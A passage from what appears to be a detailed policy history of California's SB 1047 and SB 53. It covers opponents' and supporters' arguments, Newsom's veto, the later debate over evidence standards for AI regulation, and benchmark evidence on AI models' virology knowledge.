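Legislators had written the public-information exclusion partly to satisfy people who thought chatbots only repeated what anyone could look up. But as SB 1047 approached its final votes in August 2024, its best-known opponents mostly called the danger hypothetical, said it was a matter for the federal government, or warned of damage to California's economy.

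The bill's opponents argued much of this case in open letters. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Senator Wiener on August 2, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to him five days later (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On August 15, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) quotes parts of that letter. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the state Assembly on August 19, and OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 21. Eight trade and policy groups also asked Newsom for a veto in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024).

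| Opponent | Argument about weapons or catastrophic risk | Support offered |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Making biological weapons is already a crime | Federal criminal law |
| Lofgren | "Little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm | Kapoor and colleagues |
| Eight House members | The bill favoured "hypothetical existential risks" over demonstrated ones | The immaturity of safety testing |
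| Lofgren and Eshoo | Misuse was "speculative", and controls on physical tools would work better | Existing physical controls |
| OpenAI | The federal government should manage the risk | The expertise of federal agencies |
| Eight trade and policy groups | The harms were "entirely theoretical" | The lack of past cases, and a study of whether models can learn independently |

The controlled studies by RAND and OpenAI were the best evidence available to opponents, but Lofgren, Eshoo, the trade groups and OpenAI itself cited neither in these letters. They also didn't claim that the information was freely available. They put the burden of proof on the bill's supporters, so it was enough for them that nobody had proved the danger.

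### The House Democrats

Kapoor and colleagues' paper supports Lofgren's claim only in a narrow sense. They called the evidence insufficient, which doesn't mean that the danger is small. The paper was also about open models, while SB 1047 covered closed ones too.

Lofgren thought the legislature should concentrate on harms that were already happening, such as discrimination, misinformation and faked sexual images. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) answered that California usually considers bills one at a time, whereas Congress often combines them. He listed nine other AI bills before the legislature, several of them on the subjects she had named.

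She also cited NTIA's report from the previous month, which advised against restricting open models for the time being. The report was good support for her worry that the bill would discourage companies from publishing weights. But NTIA also wanted more evidence about dangerous models and, where the law allowed, compulsory audits of some closed ones. Parts of the bill resembled these requests, since SB 1047 would have required annual audits and an assessment before each release.

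Lofgren's main objection was that the science of AI safety was too young to support Wiener's bill. Developers had no standardised test that could establish with confidence whether a model might cause a critical harm. She was right about biology, as the argument over the January studies had shown. Wiener replied that legislators who waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything, and that the federal government's standards institute had just published detailed draft guidance.

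Weak tests would have made the bill less protective, because a company might miss a dangerous ability and still show that it had taken reasonable care. They would also have made it harder for companies to know what the law required. But a legal duty to test would have given companies a reason to improve the tests, and without that duty they could stop testing whenever it became expensive.

Lofgren and Eshoo addressed weapons more directly. They wanted federal rules on the physical tools needed to make them. They argued that if California stopped a developer from publishing a dangerous model, someone could publish a similar one in another state, and Californians could download it. The bill would therefore have "minimal effect" on anyone trying to build a weapon.

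NTIA had also considered physical controls as an alternative to restricting models. Such controls work regardless of which model an attacker uses, or whether the attacker uses one at all. But a government can regulate both materials and models. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that "robust controls" already existed for many physical threats, but they did not specify in the letter which biological materials those controls covered.

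The bill's opponents were less convincing about developers in other states. Wiener pointed out that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its offices. A company that had spent $100 million training a model would have had to give up its customers in California, the world's fifth-largest economy, to avoid the law. A foreign developer might have accepted that, so the bill could not have kept every dangerous model off the internet. But it would have covered the American companies most likely to build one.

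### Investors, trade groups and OpenAI

Andreessen Horowitz's letter lists seven objections to the bill, about startups, criminal penalties, civil liability, the economy, vague wording, the shutdown requirement and the treatment of open models. The firm also thought the bill was unconstitutional. On biological weapons, it argued that existing law prohibits making them, so a law aimed at AI would bring "little marginal benefit".

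This objection doesn't account for the difference between punishing an attacker and making a developer careful. Murder is a crime too, but governments still regulate who can store explosives and how. Another criminal charge may not deter someone planning to kill thousands of people, but a company with investors and customers has good reason to avoid a lawsuit.

The trade groups were correct that no one was known to have used an AI model to cause mass casualties, but such attacks would be so rare that a few years without one is weak evidence about the risk. Their other evidence was a study which concluded that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and so pose no existential threat. That conclusion is about what a model might do by itself, and a model that can't learn independently could still give an attacker useful answers.

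OpenAI argued that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks have national security implications and that federal agencies have the expertise to manage them. It did not describe the risk from biological weapons as small. It wrote that the country's defences would weaken if states competed with those agencies for the few specialists available. This is a reasonable argument about which government should act, but it gave California little reason to wait unless the federal government was about to pass binding rules. OpenAI pointed to an executive order, voluntary commitments by companies and several bills in Congress.

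Wiener complained that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Two former OpenAI employees wrote to Newsom to criticise the company's opposition. They argued that OpenAI had already promised to do most of what the bill required, and that its opposition raised doubts about those promises. Crouse (2024) reports in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* that OpenAI said the two had mischaracterised its position.

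Other opponents emphasised innovation. Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned in an op-ed that the bill "will harm our budding AI ecosystem", particularly smaller developers. Nancy Pelosi sided with Li, calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger*, which quotes both). According to Crouse, Meta, Google and OpenAI wrote letters asking for more caution so that the law would not hinder AI's growth. Someone could accept these arguments and still think that AI might help people make biological weapons.

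### What the supporters cited

Wiener described the biological danger to Lofgren more fully than any of the opponents' letters did, but most of his evidence was the kind that had alarmed officials in 2023. He cited Bloomberg's article about the demonstrations in Washington, Dario Amodei's Senate testimony and a paper that OpenAI had published with GPT-4. An unnamed expert who had tested one of the models intensively said that the tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" in a year. Kevin Esvelt expected that advanced models would soon be able to create new pathogens.

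Wiener concluded from this that current models were "rapidly approaching a dangerous level of capability in building biological weapons". In their exchange, neither he nor Lofgren mentioned the controlled studies by RAND and OpenAI. Statements by testers are some evidence of progress, but they don't establish how close a model is to helping someone who lacks the testers' expertise.

Wiener had already conceded that the models then available were not dangerous enough to regulate. In a July 1 letter to Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), he explained that the bill's threshold would spare developers from testing many models already known to "lack the ability to cause critical harm". On this view, the null results of January were a reason to exempt existing models but not to reject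 a law about later ones.

Wiener was too certain, since neither study could prove that the models gave no help. But the point about timing was sound. Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that the computing power used for training was growing 4.1-fold a year. The largest models of June 2024 had used a tenth of the computing power set as the bill's threshold. At that growth rate, developers would have reached the threshold in about 20 months, so the bill would mainly have applied to models from 2026 onwards.

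Other supporters made stronger claims about existing AI systems. Gandhi, vice president for political affairs at Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, replied to the House Democrats that critical harms were "no longer purely hypothetical". In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi added that AI systems had "already provided practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons". This second claim went well beyond the published research. In the Llama 2 hackathon, for example, no participant had obtained enough information to get the virus, and nobody had tried to acquire one. The claim was also hard to reconcile with Wiener's statement that existing models lacked the ability to cause critical harm.

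The bill's most famous scientific supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI. Bengio called the bill "a positive and reasonable step", according to Brice. Hinton said that forty years earlier nobody, including himself, would have predicted how far AI would progress, and that the risks were "very real". His statement, which Senator Scott Wiener's office published in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, does not mention biological weapons. He and Bengio could speak with authority about how quickly AI might improve, which was one of the advocates' premises, but they had no comparable expertise on whether a novice could make a virus.

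In the same release, Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund warned that catastrophic threats from AI "may materialize quickly". In September, supporters could also cite OpenAI's risk rating of its new o1 model. Their case for urgency depended on such signs of progress because they had no trial showing that a model had made anyone more capable of carrying out an attack.

### Anthropic's amendments

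Anthropic had done as much as any company to publicise the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons, but it did not support SB 1047 as it stood in early summer. According to Brice, the company argued that the bill would create complex legal duties and stifle innovation. It objected to a provision that would have let the Attorney General sue a developer for negligence even if no disaster had occurred.

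Wiener accepted many but not all of the company's proposals. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) calls the change to enforcement the most significant. The final text allowed the Attorney General to sue only once a critical harm had occurred or was imminent. Crouse lists other changes, including a standard of "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance" and a small board instead of the new regulatory division Wiener had proposed.

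Brookings judged that the change to enforcement greatly reduced the bill's power to protect the public. This seems right for biological weapons, especially for open models. If a developer released dangerous weights after careless testing, the state might have had to wait until someone was close to using them, and by then no court could recall the copies. The risk of a later lawsuit would still have encouraged care, but few companies could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so that incentive would have been weakest for disasters of that size.

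After the amendments, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In Brice's account, the main benefits Anthropic identified were greater openness about safety and more pressure on companies to invest in reducing risk. The company still worried that the state might enforce the law too broadly or demand too many reports. Amodei wrote that it was "critical" to have some framework that roughly met the company's requirements, even if that framework was not SB 1047.

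The amendments did not win over the other large developers. But one of the companies the bill would have regulated had helped rewrite it, which made it harder to dismiss as the work of people who knew nothing about the industry.

### The charge that opponents misdescribed the bill

Wiener accused Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz of making "highly inflammatory distortions". Y Combinator had claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". At that stage the bill required developers to certify some safety information under penalty of perjury. Perjury, as Wiener pointed out, means telling a deliberate lie, so a mistaken prediction about a model would not have been a crime.

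Andreessen Horowitz denied that it had misled anyone. In its August letter, the firm argued that company officers would have to swear to uncertain judgements about how likely and how severe disasters might be. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, it said, which would bury the useful warnings. This is a fair criticism of the certification, but it doesn't support Y Combinator's claim about jail. Legislators removed the penalty of perjury in August and relied on civil penalties for false statements.

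Critics also commonly complained that the bill demanded the impossible. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* claimed that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. Brookings pointed out that an earlier version had required only "reasonable assurance" and had explicitly said this did not mean full certainty. The final standard, reasonable care, was even less demanding.

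The dispute over startups was less one-sided. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the bill applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, regardless of how much they spent. Brookings thought the firm had misread the definition of a developer. The August amendments then specified that anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning an open covered model would not count as its developer. This change could mean the old wording was unclear, or only that legislators wanted to end a misunderstanding.

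Li and Lofgren objected to the shutdown duty, which they called a "kill switch". Lofgren wrote that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model if its developer could turn it off at any time. Wiener answered that the duty applied only to copies in the developer's possession, and that he had amended the bill to make this clear. Brookings found the text more ambiguous than he suggested. One part of the June version limited the duty to copies under the developer's control, but another applied it to "a covered model" without that limit. Legislators fixed the wording in August, after Li and Lofgren had criticised it.

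Even without the shutdown duty, the bill might have discouraged companies from publishing weights. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, told Roll Call that a developer could test a model properly and still face liability because someone else had modified it. He compared this to telling people never to produce raw materials that others might turn into something dangerous. Gandhi replied that anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning would take over responsibility for the result. However, removing a model's safeguards costs far less than that; Brookings put the price at under $2.50 for 45 minutes' work.

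How much this burdened a developer depended on how dangerous the model was. A developer who published a model that gave attackers no material help had little to fear from the bill. But if the model could guide a novice through making a weapon, a jury might well decide that releasing it was careless, since the developer would have known how easily people can strip out safeguards. Critics and supporters could therefore both read the clause correctly and still differ over its effect on open models, because they disagreed about what future models would be able to do.

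The four misrepresentations that Brookings identified concerned the safety standard, perjury, the shutdown duty and which developers the bill covered. None was about biological weapons. Correcting them would have settled what the bill required, but not whether the danger justified those requirements.

### The veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) does not mention biological weapons, the RAND study or OpenAI's trial. He wrote more generally of "catastrophic harm" and risks to national security.

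Newsom's main objection was that the bill selected models by the cost and amount of computing used to train them. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. Biological design tools are a good example, though he didn't mention them. His argument better supported adding a rule for dangerous small models than rejecting one for large models, because the veto left both unregulated.

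He also complained that the bill ignored whether people were using a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Those criteria make sense for software that screens job applicants or helps doctors choose a treatment, but they are much less useful for biological weapons, because an attacker could use an ordinary chatbot at home. A general-purpose model would look harmless by this standard until someone misused it, so the bill called for developers to test what a model could do.

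Newsom wrote that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. The blogger Zvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that most of the required safeguards amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. He left out the bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. But that ban depended on what the whole model could do, so a developer would not have had to justify each basic function separately.

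In the passage most relevant to the evidence, Newsom refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He didn't define the phrase. "Trajectory" suggests a study of how models' abilities change over time, but RAND and OpenAI had each measured the effect of particular models at one moment. Casagrande's comparison of older and newer models was closer to what Newsom seemed to want, but Casagrande had published no scores.

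Wiener's office called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". Wiener had evidence that models were improving and that experts were worried, but little evidence for the bill's threshold. In July he had defended the threshold of 10^26 operations by saying that it excluded existing models and matched the one in President Biden's executive order. No published study had shown that models became dangerous at that point, in biology or anything else. Newsom's demand for evidence was therefore a fair challenge to the threshold, though he didn't specify what findings would satisfy him.

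In his veto message, Newsom wrote that he disagreed with anyone who said there was "no problem here to solve", and that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He accepted that the state might need to regulate AI without the federal government, the opposite of what OpenAI and Lofgren had wanted. Wiener objected that the message treated the risks as urgent while insisting on caution. Urgency and caution are compatible if someone can gather the missing evidence quickly. Newsom said he would work on this with several experts, including Li, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

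### Explanations of the veto

Some of the bill's supporters blamed the technology industry for its failure. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, another co-sponsor, said the failure showed the "enduring power and influence" of wealthy companies that wanted to avoid regulation. The companies had a financial interest in the outcome. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* notes that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both owned stakes in OpenAI, and that the bill's duties fell mainly on large developers. After the veto, Marc Andreessen publicly thanked Newsom for choosing economic growth over "safetyism" and "doomerism".

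But legislators had heard much of the same lobbying and passed the bill anyway. The Assembly approved it 49 to 15, as Wiener's office reported in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and the Senate approved it 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. If industry pressure decided the matter, it must have worked better on the governor than on most of the legislature, which is possible because a single person made the final decision. The public letters don't show whether it did, because they don't record what anyone told Newsom in private.

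The intervention by members of Congress was more unusual. GovTech's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called it a "rare move" into state politics. The intervention gave a Democratic governor support from his own party for rejecting a bill that Democrats had written. His veto message also contains traces of the House members' arguments. Newsom described federal work "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", the exact words Lofgren had used in her letter to Wiener. Both also described the field as still in its infancy. These might be stock phrases, but the resemblance makes it more likely that Newsom or his staff had read the House members' case and found it useful.

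Lofgren welcomed the veto in *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), repeating that a framework for AI risk should be "based on empirical data" and that the federal government should handle the issue. Newsom had agreed with her first point but largely rejected the second.

Newsom raised economic concerns in his veto message. He began his argument by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation. The eight House members had told him that the bill would create "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit". Their argument depended on the evidence of danger as well as on economics, because the weaker that evidence was, the less economic harm it would take to outweigh the law's benefit.

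The opponents also relied on one another, which makes their separate influence hard to measure. Pelosi cited Li and the House members when she came out against the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the House members, as *Lies and deception* points out. The trade groups quoted the House members too. Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) lists technology companies, prominent researchers and members of Congress together as the bill's opponents before the veto. A governor who heard the same objection from all three groups might have given it more weight than it deserved.

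The dispute over biological weapons probably affected the veto mainly by making it easier to call the danger "hypothetical". If RAND or OpenAI had found in January that a chatbot greatly improved people's plans for an attack, Lofgren would have had trouble writing that there was little scientific evidence of such harm, and Newsom would have needed a different complaint about empirical support. But neither of them mentioned those studies, so this is an inference from what the studies did not find. Many of the other objections, about liability, open models, startups and federal authority, would have remained after a clear finding of danger. Newsom's complaint about size and cost might have become stronger if the dangerous model had been a small one.

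## Demands for evidence after the veto

Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis, but neither he nor the bill's other leading critics said how much evidence would be enough. Researchers took up that question in the months around the veto. A government that waits for proof of a catastrophic risk may not get it until a catastrophe happens, but acting without proof may burden a useful technology needlessly.

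### A high standard for "highly committal" policy

Five days before the veto, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a short statement on how evidence should guide AI law (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They thought a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risk might do more harm than good. The seventeen included Fei-Fei Li, who had campaigned against SB 1047, and Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford.

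They expected much more powerful and risky models "in the near future" and wanted governments to fund research on marginal risk across a wide range of dangers, including biological ones. They also favoured transparency requirements for advanced models, possibly with a public registry, and an early-warning system that combined laboratory tests before release with reports of harm afterwards. They saw no solid evidence for the computing thresholds in President Biden's executive order and the European Union's AI Act.

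The most useful idea from Bommasani and colleagues was a "blueprint" that would match possible findings to policy responses in advance. For biology, an entry might specify what a government should do if a trial showed that a model let novices complete difficult laboratory work. People who disagree about how likely that result is could still agree on the response. But they left the entries to a series of future meetings, and set four milestones: a list of risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a list of possible policies, and the blueprint.

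They also didn't define "highly committal" or "high". A ban on publishing weights would surely count as highly committal, but a duty to disclose test results probably wouldn't, since they supported transparency requirements. SB 1047 contained both kinds of rules, so their statement could more easily support rejecting part of the bill than all of it.

### Rules that produce evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied that demanding too much evidence before regulating can prevent people from gathering it. They called the four milestones "unworkably vague" and pointed out that other researchers had already published a large catalogue of AI risks, which arguably met the first milestone.

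Casper and colleagues based their argument on the distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label requirement is about process. They accepted that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but thought it was a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information at a much lower cost.

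They doubted that the information would appear without such rules. Companies choose what to disclose, and lawyers often advise them not to write down dangers that an opponent could later use in court. Researchers also give some harms less attention because they are hard to measure. And a good safety record can mislead people about rare disasters, as the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful launches did before it exploded in 1986. The lack of AI-assisted biological attacks could mislead people in the same way.

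Casper and colleagues proposed fifteen measures, including registration of advanced models, internal and independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, by February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of these and the United States had adopted one, a government institute for AI safety.

They considered the objection that process rules would lead to heavier ones, and replied that if this happened, it would be because the new evidence had persuaded policymakers. That is a good answer if officials read the evidence fairly, but it won't reassure people who share 1a3orn's view that regulators tend to avoid risk whatever the test results.

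The dispute was also about motives. Transformer observed that many people calling for evidence-based policy were critics of SB 1047 who doubted that AI could be catastrophic. Casper and colleagues compared some of these calls to the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation by emphasising doubt. They reported that five of the seventeen researchers, Li among them, had business ties that the statement did not disclose. One was a Meta vice president, and the other four were co-founders of other technology companies. A note added to the statement in October 2024 acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name the companies.

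Readers should have known about those ties. But the statement used no secret data, so anyone could judge its argument without trusting its authors. The tobacco comparison also has limits, as AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* acknowledges. Some AI company leaders publicise the dangers of their own technology, as Anthropic's had with biological weapons.

The two groups disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Both wanted more transparency, and both thought weak evidence could justify delaying the most restrictive rules. Casper and colleagues thanked Bommasani for discussing the subject with them. The main difference was that Bommasani and colleagues worried about laws based on too little evidence, while Casper and colleagues worried that governments would never get the evidence without a law requiring it.

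### The governor's working group

Bommasani and Casper both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio led and 96 experts helped prepare. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Measures they adopt early, on limited evidence, may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in what AI can do may leave society unprepared or make the danger impossible to reduce.

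This dilemma was a starting point for *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report came from the expert group that Newsom had convened when he vetoed SB 1047. Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Bommasani and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment were the lead writers. Five of the group's leaders, lead writers and senior advisers had signed the September statement. Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, reviewed the draft.

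The group published the draft on March 18, 2025, received more than 60 responses, and issued its final version on June 17. The draft urged lawmakers to anticipate risks that nobody had yet observed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations* (2025). With so many signatories of the September statement involved, the group might have been expected to demand strong proof before any new law.

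In the final version, the group argued that evidence includes simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies as well as recorded harm. It wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would cause extensive harm. This is a fair reply to the trade groups that had dismissed SB 1047's harms as "entirely theoretical". But predictions about biology deserve less confidence, because nobody has a theory of how much a chatbot helps a novice in a laboratory that is as well tested as the physics of nuclear explosions.

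The group's list of revisions includes several new paragraphs on evidence of risk. In the final version, it wrote that the evidence that AI could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had grown "even since the release of the draft". It cited these sources:

- OpenAI's February 2025 rating of its own models as a medium risk in this area
- Anthropic's February warning that its next model might need stronger safeguards, and its May announcement that it had added them
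- OpenAI's April statement that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats
- a test on which OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists

The two February items predate the March draft, so they aren't evidence of what changed after it. The group also cited a warning from Google, but the words it quoted were about cyberattacks. The new evidence on biology was therefore the virology test and the statements by OpenAI and Anthropic. The group mostly described what models knew and how their developers rated them. It left out a controlled trial reported in the document it cited for Anthropic's new safeguards. In that trial, people using the model scored about 2.5 times as high on their plans for acquiring a biological weapon as people with only the internet.

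Elsewhere in the final version, the group still called the evidence on biological attacks "inconclusive" and advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk. Evidence can grow and remain inconclusive, so the two statements are consistent. But Anthropic's trial would have supported the claim of growing evidence better than the companies' ratings did, because it measured uplift, although only on paper and with Anthropic testing its own model. The passage on growing evidence was probably the closest the group came to the "empirical trajectory analysis" that Newsom had wanted, and it consisted mostly of companies' successive judgements about their own products.

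The group did not endorse or oppose any bill. It recommended that policymakers require more transparency, protect whistleblowers and independent evaluators, and set up a system for reporting harm. It thought lawmakers should not use training compute as their only threshold, though compute might serve as an easy first filter. Thresholds based on a model's tested abilities would match the danger more closely, but the group wasn't sure which tests were reliable enough.

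In July, all seventeen signatories of the September statement joined Chayes, Cuéllar and Singer in publishing *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) in *Science*. According to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, the paper explains how policymakers can "grow the evidence base now". Casper and colleagues had asked for something similar.

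### SB 53

Senator Wiener intended his next bill, SB 53, to put the group's recommendations into law. Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. Like the earlier bill, it applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it replaces most of the earlier bill's demands with disclosure requirements.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
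| Safety plan | Written protocol, with a redacted copy published | Published framework, which the developer must follow |
| Risk assessment | Required before release | Summary published by the time of release |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

The framework and the risk summaries are mandatory only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the law sets no specific standards for these documents. A developer must explain how it decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, but it chooses the tests and thresholds itself. Since the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, a company with a vague framework is less likely to be fined than one that makes precise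 promises.

Legislators also departed from the group's advice. The group had warned against thresholds based on company size, because small developers such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. Under SB 53, a developer with little revenue has to publish only basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

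Incident reports will provide little early warning about biological weapons. A weapon made with a model's help becomes a "critical safety incident" only once it has caused harm. Any earlier warning would have to come from the developer's published assessments, its confidential reports on models it uses internally, or a whistleblower. Developers of open models would have even less to report, since they can't monitor how people use them.

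SB 53 is mostly what Casper and colleagues call process regulation. Unlike SB 1047, though, it does not let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of similar companies, which is one of the fifteen measures they list. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined had such a rule. Without one, a company has less reason to make its safety plan better than its competitors'.

Some of those involved in the SB 1047 dispute took a different position on SB 53. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only qualified approval, supported the new bill. Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed SB 53, though the legislation had changed at least as much as his views. Wiener had left out SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored the weaker bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group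 TechNet still opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it further, although the committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to consider the latest amendments.

The bill changed more than legislators' account of the biological danger did. In its September 2025 analysis, the committee illustrated the danger with the 2023 MIT classroom exercise, which had no control group. It cited the working group's report elsewhere but did not use the newer findings in that passage.

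### The two standards in January 2024

Suppose that at the end of January 2024, just after RAND and OpenAI published their studies, a regulator had to decide whether a company could release the weights of a model as capable as GPT-4.

The standard that Bommasani and colleagues proposed would have required the regulator to have strong evidence of marginal risk before blocking the release. The two new studies made the right comparison and found no significant difference, so the regulator would have had to allow it. The regulator could still have paid for larger trials, including one of models without safeguards, and begun work on a blueprint.

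It would also have had to decide what counted as strong evidence. The hard case would have been OpenAI's disputed result on accuracy, which was significant only without the correction for multiple tests. A regulator worried about false alarms would have disregarded it, while one more worried about missing a real danger would have ordered a repeat of the trial. The September statement doesn't indicate which would have been right.

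Casper and colleagues' approach would probably have led to the same decision on the release, since they accepted that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules. But without first proving any danger, the regulator could have required companies to register their models, report their risk assessments and let independent evaluators examine their work. Anthropic, for example, might have had to share in confidence the test scores it had withheld from the public. NTIA, which had to rely on volunteered comments and published research that spring, would have had much better evidence for its July report.

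But these duties wouldn't necessarily have led developers to measure uplift. Casper and colleagues designed their measures to apply to every kind of risk, so a developer could have met a general duty to assess risk by giving its model a written biology test. The regulator would have had to require a controlled trial to find out whether the model helped people.

SB 53 would have been of no use in January 2024, because its computing threshold was well above anything in use at the time. GPT-4 and both of RAND's chatbots would have been exempt. Casper and colleagues defended computing thresholds for process rules by arguing that the worst likely error was some unnecessary paperwork. Here the error would have been in the other direction, since the threshold would have excluded every model whose abilities people were arguing about.

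Even if compulsory reports had revealed a serious danger, a duty to report would not by itself have let a regulator stop a release. The regulator would also have needed the power to act on the findings, under conditions set in advance, much as Bommasani and colleagues had imagined in their blueprint. Otherwise it would have had to ask the legislature for that power, and the company could have published the weights while legislators debated.

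## Knowledge tests and developers' own risk ratings

By the time California adopted SB 53, the largest AI companies had been rating the biological danger of their own models for more than a year. They relied heavily on written tests, which they could repeat quickly for every new model.

In a written test, researchers ask a model questions and grade its answers. Uplift studies, such as RAND's, instead compare how people perform with and without the model. A model can do very well on a written test and still be of little use to a person. Similarly, someone with an expert surgeon on the phone still can't safely remove an appendix, and may not know what to describe to the surgeon.

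Zhang and colleagues measured part of this gap in February 2026, using biology tasks that people can do on a computer. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* quotes them as saying that models' high scores had left it unclear whether novices would do better with a model than with the internet. Novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. So by 2026 a study had found a statistically significant benefit on computer-based tasks, which the studies of January 2024 had not. But the novices still did worse than the LLMs alone, so some of the models' knowledge did not reach their users.

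### The Virology Capabilities Test

In April 2025, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which was meant to measure the practical judgement that scientists pick up in the laboratory. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions based on their own experiments. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and writers and reviewers did not know each other's identities. SecureBio then removed every question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, leaving 322, most with an image. A typical question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

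To get a human score for comparison, SecureBio gave virologists questions from the areas they considered their strongest. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, points out that the virologists averaged 22.1% even though they could use the internet.

| | Score | Share of virologists outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Average virologist | 22.1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
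| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (before release) | 52.0% | 100% |

The last score comes from April 2026, when SecureBio tested an unreleased version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already outscored every virologist.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, was the first model to outscore the median virologist on the test. It came out within weeks of the null results from RAND and OpenAI, and five months before NTIA wrote that no current model offered uplift. Nobody could have known then how it compared with virologists, because the test didn't exist yet. The score is another reason to think NTIA was too confident, though it doesn't refute NTIA's statement, because a high score isn't the same as uplift.

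In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models on eight biology tests, including the text-only VCT questions. The best score on those questions rose more than fourfold between models released in November 2022 and those released in April 2025. These results are closer to the "empirical trajectory analysis" that Newsom had wanted than Casagrande's unpublished scores were.

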